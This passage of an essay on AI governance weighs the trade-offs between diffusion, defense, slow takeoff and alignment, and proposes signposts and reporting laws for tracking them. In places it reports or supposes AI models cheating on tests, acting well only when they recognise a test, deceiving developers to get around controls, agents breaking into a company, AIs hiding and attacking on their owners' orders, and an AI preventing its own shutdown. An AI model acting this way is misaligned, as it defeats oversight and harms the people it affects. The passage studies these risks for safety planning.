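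Jedlička raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that reinforces the decline and leave out the people who would resist it. Workers can organize, and voters can demand limits on what AI may decide. The history of the British monarchy supports him, because kings lost their power through open conflict. One was executed after losing a civil war, and another was deposed in a revolution. This is only partly comforting, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. People would also have to resist while institutions still needed them. Workers at a power station can cut off a city's electricity by striking today, but they could not do so once machines run the station.

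## How the conditions work against one another

A step that improves one of the four conditions for a distributed exit often damages another. For example, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it gave a model close to the frontier to small developers and hospital security teams, but also to attackers. Some conflicts between the conditions are logical and would remain under any policy, while others come from the way companies and governments now compete.

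Most proposals for easing conflicts between the conditions give somebody limited control. One test of whether such a design is still a distributed exit is whether everyone else could defend themselves if whoever held that control failed or turned hostile.

### Diffusion and defense

Diffusion and defense necessarily conflict for open-weight models, because nobody can publish weights to well-meaning people only. Two things make the conflict less severe. Rivals need broad ability to keep a leader in check, while the worst misuse depends on a few particular skills, such as designing pathogens. The companies best placed to check a leader also train their own models, so they don't depend on published weights.

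That leaves room for compromise. A paper quoted in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) treats the content of a release, its timing and its distribution as separate choices, each of which affects misuse risk and concentration of power differently. Changing the content has achieved little so far, since Moonshot's filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain in hacking ability. Staged release changes the timing and distribution. Selected defenders get the model first, as in Project Glasswing, followed by paying customers whose use the developer can monitor, and the public gets the weights last.

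The delay before the last stage has to be long enough for defenders to prepare and short enough that users of open weights don't fall too far behind the leader. Suppose defenders need T months, capability doubles every D months, and people want those users to stay within a factor k of the leader. By the lead-ratio formula, the delay has to be between T and D × log₂ k. With k = 2, the upper limit is D. If defenders need six months, any delay from six to twelve months works when capability doubles yearly. When capability doubles every six months, only a delay of exactly six months works, and when it doubles every two months, no delay does. Delayed open weights are therefore a good compromise if takeoff is slow or defenders speed up along with capability, and a poor one otherwise.

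A deliberate delay also fails if one capable developer ignores it. If ten developers could publish a comparable model, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all ten would wait would be about 35 percent. Some delay occurs without agreement, because developers with less computing power take longer to catch up. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and people can build sufficient defenses in the meantime. This delay needs no gatekeeper, but nobody can extend it if defenders need more time.

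Staged release still counts as a distributed exit if several developers run their own programs, so that a hospital refused by one can apply to another, and if the developers eventually release the weights. If one government could postpone every release indefinitely, the public would depend on that government's goodwill. Setting release dates in advance would make indefinite postponement harder.

### Diffusion and a slow takeoff

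More developers near the frontier can mean more racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe would hurt all of them, so with three laboratories each one counts only a third of the danger it adds. In the model, adding laboratories makes each of them race harder. In the main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research.

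The exact figures deserve little weight because Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario and sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The mechanism is more believable, since it assumes only that the winner keeps the prize while everyone shares the danger.

Close rivals can also make countries less willing to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or observe a moratorium. If its rival observes the moratorium, the country in front does too when

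C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

C is the harm from a catastrophe and W is the loss from coming second, both measured against the value of winning. B is the advantage of racing while the other side pauses, s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, and P is the leader's chance of losing if both sides behave alike. Suppose, for illustration, that W is 1, s is 0.9 and e^(−B) is 0.5. A leader with a 10 percent chance of losing would observe the moratorium even if a catastrophe were no worse for it than coming second. If the countries were level, the leader would observe it only if the harm from a catastrophe were at least 1.5 times the value of winning. In this model, diffusion makes the leader harder to restrain when it lets the follower catch up.

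Complete diffusion has the opposite effect. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, publication is late and partial, and it also reaches foreign rivals. Development may be fastest when there is enough diffusion to keep many developers in the race but too little to remove the prize for winning. Complete publication would also give attackers every finding, so it would ease this conflict but worsen the one with defense.

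Can competitors slow down without an authority over them? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies whose AI becomes dangerous once the better of the two gets ahead of safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Let α measure how much a company's profit grows with its own progress, and β how much its rival's progress reduces that profit. Starting level with each other and with safety research, the two companies do better by keeping to its pace than by both racing forever if the effective rate of disaster is at least

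(1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth they get by racing. If safety research moves at half their top speed and joint racing raises profits by 20 percent a year, the threshold is a disaster rate of 10 percent a year. The first two figures are invented.

That condition concerns their joint interest, but each company might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing survives when the danger is low and only mutual restraint survives when it is high. In between, either can persist, so a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Publishing data on unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, is an easy way to reduce the conflict.

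Restraint between countries looks harder. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that no global authority can enforce an agreement and that a country can copy weights or train models in secret. Under the paper's assumptions, everyone accelerates even though all would be better off if they held back. A race can also destroy the openness that would help to end it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China, the likely rivals, to cooperate on safety research.

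Companies have endorsed restraint more readily than they have accepted limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the call. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Restraint by one company also achieves little, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

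A binding limit could freeze the existing leaders in place, as critics of government intervention have warned. The limit would also become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other side would have to respond. In one example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months. Matching safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Diffusion helps a little because a follower learns less from a paused leader as the gap closes, which makes the lead last longer than one might expect.

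Diffusion and slowness conflict strongly under current policy, but the conflict is not logically necessary. Many developers can go slowly if they can see one another's progress and the same limit binds them all.

### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin's "soft pause" is meant to create such a limit without choosing who may continue. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's data centers and spare another's, and a military exemption would be hard to arrange. Laptops and other consumer devices would keep working. Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage extending the scheme to them.

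In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centers. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin answered that policymakers should prepare a pause button to use if the danger becomes more acute, and that limits on large installations could hurt smaller, decentralized ones.

By Tadepalli's formula for the pace of software progress, a pause that cut researchers' access to chips would slow research most once AI had taken over the work, which is also when a takeoff could be fastest. Human researchers left with a tenth of their chips would work at about 35 percent of their old pace, and with a hundredth at about 13 percent. If AI did all the research, the same cuts would reduce the pace to 10 percent and 1 percent.

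The same shutdown would also affect defenders. A hospital that rents AI from a data center to check its software would lose access to the AI, while a criminal running a small open-weight model on a home computer would not. Since the signatures are all-or-nothing, the three bodies could not exempt the hospital. During the shutdown, defenders would have to run smaller models or do work that needs little computing, such as installing existing patches and air filters.

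Requiring all three signatures also gives each body the power to stop the world's industrial AI. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 14 percent. Accepting any two signatures would cut that chance to 0.7 percent, but then a single body that saw a real danger could not stop the chips.

A soft pause of a year or two can still be part of a distributed exit. The signatories can halt AI but cannot use the chips themselves, and people would keep their consumer devices and physical defenses if the signatories abused their position. A permanent pause would have to cover ever smaller machines as AI came to need less computing power, and the signatories would come to resemble a securing actor.

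### Diffusion and alignment

Close rivals leave one another little time to spend on alignment. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model of this problem by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each team can give up some safety for a better chance of winning, and every cut encourages the others to cut too. The incentive depends on "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. With n evenly matched teams, each expects a payoff of

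safety × [1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e)],

where safety is the chance that the race ends without disaster. With four teams and full enmity, e = 1, a team values only its own victory and expects a quarter of the value of a safe outcome. If e is 0.2, it expects 85 percent, so it has much less to gain by taking risks to win. A windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to share extremely large profits, could lower enmity in this way. It would do less for governments that fear defeat more than they want money.

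Trailing developers may be the most tempted to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simplified race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Diffusion can help trailing developers catch up, but it also brings in more participants. *To regulate or not* (2019) explains that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

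This conflict depends on policy and on the size of the alignment tax. A rule that bound every company would ease it, but spending money and chips on safety may not be enough. In Gan's main example, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent if they still race, while the common limit on research lowers it to about 4 percent. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs only time, not dedicated computing power. If more computing power could replace that time, the safety requirement would compare better with the limit.

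The best way to ease the conflict is probably to combine a common slowdown with free sharing of alignment methods. A long lead for one careful company would also provide time, but nothing would oblige the company to use that time for safety.

### Alignment and misuse

Obedient AI also obeys malicious people. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd builds a pessimistic argument on this:

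1. The first AIs with general human-level ability will probably follow orders, because obedience seems easier to build than good values and the people in charge like power.
2. If takeoff is fairly slow, it will be risky or bloody to stop everyone else from building such AIs. People in the field call a successful attempt a "pivotal act".
3. Without one, AIs that can improve themselves will spread. Any owner could order one to hide, grow stronger and attack, and whoever attacks first will probably win.
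4. The result is extinction or a permanent dictatorship, even though every AI obeyed its owner.

Herd later added that the first owners would probably foresee this and attempt a pivotal act despite the danger. The argument poses a problem for a distributed exit because the disaster it describes follows from slow takeoff, diffusion and successful alignment.

One reply to Herd argues that the second and third steps are in tension. If whoever attacks first wins, the first AI could have stopped the others, so a pivotal act was feasible. If the first AI could not have stopped them, a later attacker may fail too. Herd answers that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, which gives people a reason to put it off. A weapon beyond the reach of the first AI might also be easy for a stronger one three years later. The tension complicates the argument but does not refute it.

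Other commenters question whether attackers have such an advantage in most fields outside biotechnology. They also suggest that every owner's AI would warn that fighting leads to disaster and cooperation brings better results. Such advice might restrain governments that want to survive, but it would not restrain someone who accepts disaster or expects to survive it.

In *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, a commenter asks Herd about a world with 100 obedient AIs, none with more than 20 percent of the power, in which the others would unite against any that became dangerous. Herd doubts this arrangement would last more than a few years, because some AIs would invent new weapons and an attacker that could hide its identity might set two rivals against each other.

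Stability depends largely on how fast an AI can grow in secret. Suppose one of 100 equally powerful AIs starts doubling its power every month while the others double theirs every six months. It will be stronger than all of them together in about eight months. If its growth rate is only 10 percent higher than theirs, this will take about 33 years. An AI that ignored every safety rule might grow faster than its rivals, but hiding also has drawbacks, since it could not openly buy chips or run large factories. Herd assumes that the advantages of hiding would far outweigh these drawbacks, and the prediction of instability depends on this.

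AI that simply obeys its users necessarily conflicts with preventing misuse, because it also obeys users who intend harm. Developers can ease this conflict by building AI that refuses some orders, but only if they host the model themselves, because users can retrain open-weight copies to obey.

According to Herd, a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments might be survivable, though not indefinitely. One possible way out is surveillance by a coalition of AIs and their owners, perhaps with encryption to protect people's privacy. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but by giving the coalition a great deal of power.

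### Defense and distribution

Buterin's distinction between armoring the sheep and hunting the wolves is about who gains power from a defense. Masks, air filters and secure software protect people no matter who the attacker is. Hunting attackers means finding out what everyone is doing, and doing this thoroughly requires a single authority with universal surveillance. With several great powers, each would see the others' means of hunting as a threat. A hostile AI could also take over a central defense system and use it to attack.

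Kokotajlo replies that societies catch murderers instead of armoring everyone. That works for murder, where police usually investigate after the crime, when the murderer has killed only a few people. To stop an attack with an engineered pathogen, the authorities would have to find the attacker before the release, which requires much more surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Police forces are also numerous and answer to courts, so the example better supports having many limited authorities hunt for attackers than having one do it.

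Some defenses need a gatekeeper even without general surveillance. Someone has to choose which organizations get an AI model early and which customers may order dangerous DNA. Gatekeepers vary greatly in power. A DNA supplier can refuse an order but cannot read the customer's messages, whereas an authority that monitors all computing could learn about almost anything. Having several gatekeepers, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger this power poses but not remove it.

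Buterin also proposes making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company, for example, would then have a financial reason to secure its own machines, and no authority would need to choose the defenses. But a poor hospital could face ruin over an attack it couldn't afford to prevent, so the rule would need insurance or public money behind it.

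Another compromise puts only a few technologies, such as the means to make mirror life, under central control while AI spreads freely. This still counts as a distributed exit as long as the controlled items are rare and people can defend themselves without them. It no longer counts if AI can show anyone how to make such a weapon from ordinary materials, because the central authority would then have to control the AI too.

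Kokotajlo says the international governance he wants is "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, objects that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. A veto stops one member from using the institution to dominate the rest, but it also lets a member block action against its own program. Such a body could work well against mirror life, which threatens all five, but could fail to stop a weapon that one of them wants.

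The conflict between defense and distribution therefore depends mostly on policy. But where there is no protection against a cheap weapon, policy can't fully remove the conflict, because someone needs the power to stop people from making that weapon.

### Where the conditions help one another

A slow takeoff supports all the other conditions. It gives defenders time to install protection, widens the range of workable release delays and reduces the capability lost by spending a month on alignment. Good defense makes diffusion less dangerous and some alignment failures tolerable. A country that can protect itself also has less reason to race or strike first.

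Tamper-resistant chips and computers make power stations harder to hack, and Buterin notes that much of the same technology could help inspectors verify a treaty on advanced hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could let one country prove certain claims about its AI to another, or require several countries' approval before a large training run. Such chips could ease the conflict between diffusion and slowness because rivals would not have to rely on trust. But nobody yet has a test of dangerous capabilities that a determined cheat could not fool, or a complete list of the capabilities to test for. Buterin also warns that if militaries were exempt from a treaty, progress confined to them could increase the risk.

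Failure to meet one condition can also make others harder to meet. A faster takeoff leaves defenders less prepared, weak defense strengthens the case for secrecy, and secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. The table lists the main pairs.

| Pair | Relation | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion and defense | Logical conflict for open weights, policy conflict for hosted models | Staged release |
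| Diffusion and slow takeoff | Policy conflict | Visible progress and a common limit |
| Diffusion and alignment | Policy conflict, stronger if alignment is costly | Shared methods and a common slowdown |
| Alignment and preventing misuse | Logical conflict if AI simply obeys | Refusals in hosted AI, physical defenses |
| Defense and distribution | Mostly a policy conflict, logical where no protection exists | Protecting targets, several limited gatekeepers |
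| Slow takeoff and defense | Support | Starting the defensive work early |
| Defense and treaty verification | Support | Secure hardware |

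## Signposts that a distributed path is opening or closing

People who rely on a distributed exit need to notice that one of its conditions is failing while they can still do something about it. RAND developed a method for this kind of problem when it helped the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, which works poorly in times as uncertain as the end of the Cold War.

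### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Find the important assumptions behind a plan, meaning those whose failure would force a major change in it.
2. Ask which of them could plausibly fail in the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
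4. Choose shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, or to make it false if that would be better.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas would stay expensive, partly because European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their market. Shell's planners worked out how Soviet politics might change enough to end the limit and listed people who might lead the change. In 1985 two people on the list, Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, began working together in Moscow, so Shell's planners had a warning well before the Soviet Union opened up. This is only an anecdote, and Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove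 that a planning method works.

In their method, an action can wait for a signpost only if the warning will leave enough time for it, or if people could still carry it out quickly after the assumption has failed. Cleaning the air in American commercial buildings would take 16 years at 1,000 buildings a day, so no warning is likely to come early enough. In Buterin's soft pause, the decision to stop the chips can wait, because the three international bodies could stop them within about a week by withholding their signatures. But manufacturers need years to replace today's chips with ones that require signatures, so that work has to start before anyone knows whether the world will need a pause.

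*Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues at RAND, also applies the method to rival plans. A securing actor would need signposts too, because its plan assumes that the first dominant AI has the right goals and that somebody would notice if it didn't.

### Four tests of a good signpost

A good signpost is observable, early, specific and hard to game.

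A signpost has to be something outsiders can observe. Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The share of research that AI performs bears directly on the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff, but one company's figure is weak evidence about other companies.

A signpost is early enough if it leaves people time to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to secure its network. If an open-weight model matches a dangerous frontier model after five months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the hospital would need a forecast 13 months before the frontier model appears.

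A signpost also has to be specific to one condition. A shorter lag for open-weight models helps diffusion but leaves defenders less time, so the lag alone can't show whether the path as a whole is opening.

A signpost must also be hard for developers to game. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The proposal sets the response in advance, as RAND recommends. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

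Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead measure how companies use their chips. Each company would log every computing job and publish the share of its computing power it uses to make AI more capable. In their example, that share is 66 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

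Even good signposts give false alarms. If six indicators each had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm every quarter, the chance of at least one in any given quarter would be 47 percent. Requiring two alarms in a row from the same indicator would cut this to about 6 percent, if errors were also independent from one quarter to the next, but would delay the response by three months. A sensible compromise is to take easy precautions after one alarm and more demanding ones after two.

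### A signpost for each condition

The thresholds in this table are the author's own. No organization has adopted them, and nobody has tested how well they predict anything.

| Condition | Indicator | Latest reading | Path opening | Path closing | Publisher and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, continuous takeoff | Pace of capability growth compared with March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times at Anthropic (November 2026) | 1.5 times or less in two readings | 4 times or more | METR, once |
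| Diffusion among leaders | Independent developers with a released model within three months of the best | 4 (spring 2026) | 4 or more | 2 or fewer | Epoch AI, as models come out |
| Diffusion to everyone else | Lag of the best open-weight model on private tests | 8–10 months (undated) | Under 6 months | Over 12 months | Various testers, irregularly |
| Affordable alignment | Share of runs in which the best model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI cheats | 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0% and 50.9% (December 2026) | All four below 5% | Two or more above 10% | Gray Swan, newly launched |
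| Defense of software | Flaws patched and reported in open-source projects, and attacks on listed flaws | 3 patched and 21 reported a day; attacks on 2 of 442 flaws (November 2026) | More patched than reported for six months | Attacks on more than 5% of listed flaws | Anthropic, running totals; VulnCheck, once |
| Defense against pathogens | DNA suppliers that fill disguised orders for a dangerous virus | 36 of 38 | None | Any, once an open-weight model significantly helps novices make a known weapon | Researchers, once |

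If AI progress ran at four times the old pace, a rival three months behind would be as far behind in capability as a rival a year behind used to be. At 1.5 times, three years would bring four and a half years of progress at the old rate, and a long security program might still work with some revision. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, so a single estimate of 1.5 would be weak evidence.

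The three-month limit for leading developers comes from Kokotajlo. If only two companies are within that limit, a merger or one serious failure could leave nobody to check the remaining company. The thresholds for open-weight models are based on Mozilla's estimate that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 2 times as long as an open model that lags by six months can, and 4.5 times as long as one that lags by twelve.

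The cheating thresholds have to be far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Gray Swan's uncertainty range for a model that cheated in 4.1 percent of runs extended to 7.8 percent, so a rate above 10 percent would probably reflect a real difference. It might be possible to contain one careless developer, but two out of four would be much harder.

If software flaws were patched faster than new ones were reported, the backlog would be shrinking. If attackers exploited 5 percent of the listed flaws, that would be about ten times today's count, too large a rise to be chance. A better indicator would compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its fix is published with how long hospitals and power companies take to install the fix.

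The biological threshold is strict because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. It is also the least monitored of the six, since researchers have run the test it relies on only once. Repeating that test every year would be a cheap improvement.

### Political signposts

Governments and company boards could close a distributed path while every technical measurement still looked good. These thresholds are also the author's own.

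| Political change | Compatible with a distributed exit | Closing sign | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on open weights | A delay with a fixed end date | An open-ended ban | Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon had all published weights since late October |
| Licensing | Published criteria and a right of appeal | One authority can refuse anyone without giving reasons | New York was registering large developers |
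| Mergers and state control | Leading developers have separate owners | Two or fewer remain, or one government directs them all | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing |
| Public funding of defense | Money reaches installed equipment | Cuts while dangerous capabilities spread | Washington had cancelled mRNA vaccine projects and missed its deadline for DNA screening rules |

Political signs can come early, since a legislature usually debates a licensing law for months before it takes effect. But they often aren't specific. For example, a strict license could slow the takeoff but also drive out every small developer. Governments can game the funding signpost by announcing money they never spend, so the number of masks in warehouses is a better measure than the size of a pledge.

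### Measuring how prepared a country is

The table describes AI developers in more detail than the societies that have to defend themselves. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure a country's preparedness for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Their indicators fall into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a shortage of hospital beds.
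- Coping capacity covers what people can use right after an attack, such as medical stockpiles and emergency services. It also includes how widely organizations install patches.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term protection, such as DNA screening and training more security specialists.

The framework has been tried on Australia. About 30 percent of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyberattack, compared with an average of about 20 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2024, only 15 percent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices. Australia ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, but had no rule requiring companies to screen made-to-order DNA before selling it.

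Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score, because they had no standard for how much preparedness is enough and no matching data from other countries. This matters less for a signpost, since a country can compare its own figures from year to year. Old data are a bigger problem, because the trial relied heavily on a health security index from 2021. Rankings of this kind can also mislead. The 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world, shortly before COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans.

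The framework also leaves out loss of control, because researchers have not yet defined well enough what a society prepared for it would look like. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering it by adapting the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. A company increases vulnerability as more essential services depend on its agents. It can increase coping capacity by giving customers tools to spot a failing agent quickly, and adaptive capacity by publishing its failures so that others can avoid them. The paper tries this approach on Microsoft's public documents, which is a limited test because they describe what the company offers rather than what its customers use.

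### What hides the signal

Public scores lag the frontier by about two months in Anthropic's case. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up based on its benchmark index rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times once it included newer internal models.

Redactions hide the reasons behind a reading. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but not what it showed. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, if they kept it confidential. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR (2025) had planned regular assessments of loss-of-control risk across the industry, which would show whether Anthropic's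 pace was typical.

Models that recognize tests can appear better aligned than they are. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned, among other things, that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it cheats in 0.8 percent of all test runs, it cheats in 4 percent of the runs it takes to be real.

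Incidents in real use avoid this problem, but they may come too late. A catastrophe would be very clear evidence that defense had failed, but it would be useless as a warning. Near misses are more valuable, provided that someone is required to report them.

### What the reporting laws will show

Three American states have passed laws that will make some of this information available. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, provides the most detail. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they remove.

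The law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. These summaries could be the law's most useful early signpost, but the public will not see them. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

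Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
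- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

Under this law, only deception can trigger a report before any harm is done. If a foreign government copied the world's best model without injuring anybody, the developer would not have to report the theft. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured no one, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

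The computing threshold leaves another gap. backslashN notes that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, even counting later training, as California does. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but it would not have to report an incident involving one of the smaller ones. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition. The law's whistleblower protections also cover risks from a frontier developer's smaller models.

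From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymous, combined figures on incidents. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. An incident in February 2027 might first appear in a report in early 2028, without the company's name. By then, if AI kept advancing at twice its old pace, it would have made almost as much progress as it used to make in two years.

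New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could show whether companies follow their own plans, which published frameworks cannot. But a distributed exit may depend on decisions that governments make before the audits begin. Both laws also focus on rich developers, so they will reveal little about a small company that publishes dangerous model weights.

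### The signposts from December 2025 to December 2026

Applying the table to a single year shows how little anyone could have read from it at the start.

| Signpost | Around December 2025 | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of takeoff | No outside assessment of a company's internal pace | About twice the earlier pace | Worse, between the thresholds |
| Leading developers | No comparable count | Four close together at the last count, in spring | Past the opening threshold |
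| Open-weight lag | 3 months on Epoch AI's public index | 3 months on another public index, 8–10 on private tests | Little change, between the thresholds |
| Alignment | No comparable test | One of four developers above 10% | Between the thresholds |
| Software | Project Glasswing had not begun | About 4,500 reported flaws without a known patch | Worse, between the thresholds |
| Pathogens | The deadline for new US screening rules had passed | Gaps in screening remained | No clear progress |

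*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gave early hints about the pace. It found that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every 3.5 months for the newest models, compared with the original estimate of seven months, but warned that this might reflect METR's choice of tasks. Strong evidence came only in November, with METR's assessment of Anthropic, so someone who waited for it would have lost most of the year.

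By December, none of the six signposts had clearly crossed its closing threshold. Only the number of leading developers had crossed its opening threshold, and that count used data from spring. Powerful AI was spreading faster than the defenses against it, which makes a distributed exit more dangerous.

The year also showed that the table's test scores can miss serious incidents. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in December, but its agents had broken into another company in July, which was one of the year's most alarming events. The alignment row therefore needs a count of serious incidents in real use beside it, including those that hurt nobody.

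A pace of twice the old rate does not meet the closing threshold, so a planner who had adopted these rules in advance would not have had grounds for a global pause in November. The planner would have asked for a second reading within three months, from more than one company, and started every defense that takes longer than a year to build.

### Which closing signs people could reverse

A developer can fix a high cheating rate in its next model, legislators can repeal a bad licensing law, and companies can clear a backlog of patches. A government can restore money it has cut from vaccine research, but it can't recover the lost time.

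Nobody can take back published weights, stolen models or data that adversaries have already copied, and people might never be able to remove mirror bacteria from soil and water. A misaligned AI that could prevent its own shutdown might be just as permanent.

Other signs are developments that become harder to reverse with time. Rivals can still catch up with a company that leads in methods or chips, but they may never catch up if its AI becomes able to sabotage them. Similarly, if the state took control of the laboratories, a new government could return them to separate owners, but officials with sole control of the strongest AI would have little reason to allow this and might be able to prevent a change of government.

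Permanent losses justify acting on weaker evidence. An early response that does harm C but would prevent a loss of L is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above C/L. If C is 1 and the loss is repairable, with L equal to 3, people should act when the chance exceeds 33 percent, so they can often wait for a second reading. If the loss is permanent and L is 50, the threshold falls to 2 percent, which is too low for most of these signposts to detect.
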